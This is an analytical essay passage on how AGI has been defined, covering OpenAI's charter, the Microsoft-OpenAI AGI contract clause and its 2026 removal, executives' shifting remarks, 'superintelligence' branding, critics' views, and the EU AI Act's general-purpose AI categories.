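Until April 2026, Microsoft could have lost valuable rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI had reached AGI. The two companies therefore needed a contractual definition of AGI, and the one they chose differs from Bostrom's in ways that affect which products qualify.

### OpenAI's charter and Bostrom's human level

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Bostrom's professions test is similar, in that a machine passes if it could do most jobs at least as well as a typical human. But a machine exactly as good as a typical worker at every job would pass Bostrom's test and fail the charter's, which requires it to outperform humans.

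A product could also meet the charter's definition and fail Bostrom's test, because the charter's definition is based on economic value and Bostrom's test on the number of jobs. Suppose a town has 40 office workers who earn $90,000 each and 60 other workers who earn $40,000 each. Office work is 40% of the jobs but 60% of the wages ($3.6 million out of $6 million). If wages measure value, a system that outperformed every office worker without supervision but could do nothing else would be AGI under the charter. It would fail Bostrom's test and fall far short of his definition of superintelligence.

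The system might then lose its status because it is cheap. If it did the office work for a tenth of the old wages, that work would cost $360,000, only 13% of the town's spending on labour. At the new prices, the system would no longer outperform people at most economically valuable work, even though its abilities had not changed. The definition could avoid this only by fixing prices at a certain date, much as Bostrom limited people's tools to those of 2014.

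Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to any use of economic value in the definition. She told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, and that it favours productivity over things like care and ethical judgement. Her criticism is fair if the definition is supposed to capture intelligence, but economic value is a sensible measure for someone who wants to know how many jobs are at risk.

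The charter also refers to "systems", in the plural, which a company could read as covering a thousand narrow programs, each better than people at one job and none of them general. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead defines AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", which is closer to superintelligence and even harder to test.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests models on economically valuable work, so it could provide some evidence under the charter's definition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that the launch materials left it out. Brockman's announcement therefore lacked results from the company's most relevant test, though the omission doesn't show that Astra did badly.

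### What Microsoft stood to lose

In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which had just invested in it. Their contract became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract's definition of AGI, which is almost the same as the charter's. But the contract refers to a single system, "a highly autonomous system", which rules out the thousand narrow programs.

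Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) describes this arrangement as possible leverage for OpenAI. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, and the definition of AGI was so vague that Microsoft would have found it hard to prove such a declaration wrong.

A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes this from The Information's account of documents that OpenAI gave to investors.

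That test is much easier to apply than the charter's, but it measures commercial success. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $100 billion in profit in 2024 alone, mostly from advertising, and Bostrom classed Google's search engine as narrow. A real AGI might also earn very little if competitors offered equally good ones and drove prices down. The threshold makes more sense as protection for investors, who didn't want OpenAI to end the arrangement before they had been paid.

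Under new terms that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if the panel verified one. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but two months later they removed its consequences from the contract.

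| Period | Who decided whether AGI had arrived | What Microsoft would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI, reportedly subject to the profit test from 2023 | Its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, if the expert panel agreed | Its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods |
| Since 27 April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

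Under the October terms, OpenAI still stood to gain from a declaration, because it could then have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft and sold access to its models through other cloud companies. Microsoft would have lost its access to research methods in 2030 anyway, so an early declaration would have hurt it more than a late one.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft will continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap, under terms published in April (OpenAI, 2026). Willison inferred from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reported that it was gone. OpenAI may now use any cloud provider, and Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032 that is no longer exclusive. OpenAI therefore got much of what declaring AGI would have given it, without having to show that it had built AGI.

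Musk also tried to use the AGI exception. His original complaint, which HackerNoon reprinted, argued that OpenAI had already reached AGI, citing a statement by Microsoft's own scientists that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete version of it. If a court had agreed, GPT-4 would have fallen outside Microsoft's licence. The scientists' qualifications mattered, though, because an incomplete AGI might not outperform people at most work. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its original purpose (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but that verdict doesn't show whether GPT-4 was general.

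### Nadella's and Altman's remarks

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he did not expect AGI "as defined, at least by us in our contract", to arrive soon. He dismissed companies' own declarations of AGI as "benchmark hacking", according to Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing*. His complaint was reasonable, because a company can train a model for whichever test it plans to announce. But Microsoft would lose most from a declaration, so he had at least as strong an interest in being sceptical as OpenAI had in being enthusiastic.

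Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been less consistent. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he was calling the term not very useful. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) treats this as part of a wider industry retreat from the word. Altman later said on a podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by", Windows Central reports.

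In a Forbes profile, Altman said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs (*Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*). By the time of Astra's launch, he was calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but also suggesting that it was "sort of" here, or close.

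Altman could reasonably think that AGI is both close and a poor milestone, because if systems improve gradually, there may be no obvious moment when they become AGI. His literal and "spiritual" statements are harder to reconcile, because they conflict on whether the missing breakthroughs are necessary for AGI.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed with Altman about the marketing but doubted that the term was irrelevant to OpenAI. He told Information Age that the company needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI was then preparing to go public and was valued at more than $852 billion.

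### How AGI has moved in both directions

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that AGI could "elevate humanity". By December 2024 Altman expected AGI to arrive sooner than most people thought, and said "it will matter much less". Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* contrasts the two statements. The definition in OpenAI's charter hadn't changed, but Altman now expected much less from a system that met it.

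By September 2026, Brockman could announce an "AGI era" without defining it. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and, correctly, that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it that way. A year earlier, a formal declaration could have started a dispute with Microsoft, and as late as March 2026 a panel would have had to check it. Brockman's announcement had no such consequences, so it revealed less about what OpenAI believed it could prove.

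Other people have raised the standard for AGI. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean what he would call superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. If AGI means superintelligence, a machine as capable as an ordinary accountant, teacher and programmer combined would not qualify, although it could do far more than any one person can do for a living.

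Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Gary Marcus of raising the standard this way. Marcus had dismissed Huang's announcement as an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester objects that Marcus helped write a definition of AGI based on a well-educated adult but then turned to the ten tasks in his bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

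Some of those tasks are far beyond an educated adult. But Marcus made the bet in December 2024, ten months before the definition came out, so he did not invent harder tests in response to Astra. He and Brundage also agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of general AI. A system with seven could still be general, and anyone who cites the bet as proof that it isn't is raising the standard.

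The meaning of AGI has also narrowed. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that after AGI came to mean the ability to do work at a computer, some definitions limited it further to the economically valuable part of that work. These changes didn't happen in a neat sequence, since OpenAI was already using economic value in 2018. But the narrower meaning lets one person require less breadth and another require more depth while both call the result AGI.

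Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have proposed another goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder, they would define it when the time came rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. The ability to do research is easier to test than general intelligence, but only if someone sets the test beforehand. Otherwise the company can choose a definition that fits whatever it has built.

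### "Superintelligence" as a brand

As executives became less enthusiastic about AGI, several began talking about superintelligence instead. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, said that AGI was coming very soon but was "not the goal", because artificial superintelligence would come after it. Altman says people at OpenAI now talk more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they have reached AGI. Others rejected the term AGI, including Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, who called it "outdated", according to Gizmodo.

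*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) mentions AGI twice, while the shorter 2018 charter mentions it 12 times. Altman warns that a handful of companies could control superintelligence, and says OpenAI wants to give people "truly general AI". He published the principles the day before OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause.

Meta went further in 2025, when it reorganised its AI work under the name Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, promised people a "personal superintelligence" that would help them pursue their own goals. The laboratory's name describes an ambition, and is misleading only if customers think it describes the assistant they can use today.

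Microsoft set up a superintelligence team the same year and talked about "medical superintelligence". Like Harmonic's "mathematical superintelligence", the phrase names a field in which the claim can be tested. A hospital, for example, could compare the system with its best doctors. "Personal superintelligence" names no field, so it is unclear whose performance such a system would have to exceed.

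By late 2026 some executives were using "superintelligence" even more loosely. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* cites a CNBC report that Zuckerberg and Musk had replaced "AI" with "superintelligence" when discussing their companies' third-quarter results. This usage could cover the software that picks advertisements on Facebook, which is narrow by any definition. It would also leave no ordinary word for the kind of machine Bostrom described, at a time when forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Christiano are warning that it may be near.

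### Hanna and Bender's case against the term

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that this vagueness is useful to the people who sell AI. They say that definitions of AGI mostly suit the finances of the companies trying to build it, or the beliefs of a fringe movement. Their best example is the $100 billion profit test, in which two companies defined a supposedly scientific milestone by the amount of money investors were due.

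They think belief in AGI does harm in two ways. It encourages governments to expect that a program that predicts words can repair social services or do science by itself. It also gives executives an excuse to postpone their duties by saying a future machine will solve the problem. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has argued that people needn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change.

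Hanna and Bender also connect promises of AGI with the Stargate data-centre project and with a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, so the promises influenced legislators less than the House vote suggested. Still, anyone asked to give up money or legal protection for a future AGI should ask what the promised system will do and who bears the loss if it doesn't arrive.

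None of this settles whether a particular system is general. A drug company profits from saying that its drug works, so its word is poor evidence and patients need a trial, but the drug may still work. Huang's and Brockman's financial interests are likewise a good reason to give their announcements little weight, but not to ignore Astra's results on unfamiliar games, which the ARC Prize Foundation measured. Financial interests also don't refute Nadella, who had one in denying that AGI had arrived, or Hanna and Bender, who have a book to sell called *The AI Con*.

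Hanna and Bender describe chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words, which is now hard to reconcile with the programs and proofs that AI systems produce in 2026. Their political conclusion, that "AGI" is too vague a word to justify public spending, is stronger because it holds however capable the systems become.

### General-purpose AI in European law

The European Union's AI Act avoids the question of human-level intelligence by using a different category, the general-purpose AI model. To qualify, a model must display "significant generality", be able to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently, and be suitable for building into various other systems or applications. The test doesn't compare the model with a person, and it doesn't require autonomy, the ability to learn a new job, or success at most tasks.

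The European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 that give companies a simpler indication. A model probably qualifies if developers used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it and it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. A common estimate for a language model is

training operations ≈ 6 × adjustable numbers × tokens of training text

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Its training took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, so a model like it would exceed the legal threshold for general-purpose AI. But GPT-3 often failed at arithmetic with large numbers and could not have done an office job. A model can therefore be general-purpose in law while falling far short of every definition of AGI that requires human-level depth. The legal category is closest to what Agüera y Arcas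 and Norvig meant by "general", which was breadth without much depth.

The Commission uses computing power only as a rough guide, because regulators can estimate it before anyone has tested the model on hundreds of tasks. A model trained only to play chess or video games doesn't qualify even if it exceeds 10²³ operations, and neither does one that only transcribes speech, although its output is language. The Act requires breadth, so a lawyer could argue that a model above that threshold is too narrow to qualify or that one below it is general enough.

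The Act has a stricter category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the lower figure. Even in this category, the Act compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced existing models, not with people's. The best models could therefore be in the stricter category even if AI stopped improving well below human level, and the law would need no new category if every leading model became superhuman.

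Companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. For models with systemic risk, they must also assess and reduce serious dangers and report serious incidents. These duties don't depend on whether anyone calls a model AGI, so Brockman's announcement didn't change OpenAI's obligations in the EU. Constantin notes that the EU has no check before release either, and the Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

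The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A laboratory could therefore, in principle, build an AGI, keep it for research and fall outside the rules that apply to a much weaker chatbot.

European law also has to separate models from the products built around them, because it gives the providers of each different duties. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews existing definitions and finds the boundary unclear. It proposes that a model consists of its architecture and the numbers learned in training, while a system adds other components, including an interface. By that definition, Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on unfamiliar games came from two systems that contain the same model.

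The distinction can determine who is responsible when something goes wrong. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the makers of the underlying model, because parts the developers had added led the model to produce the material. The court did not need to assess how intelligent the model was.
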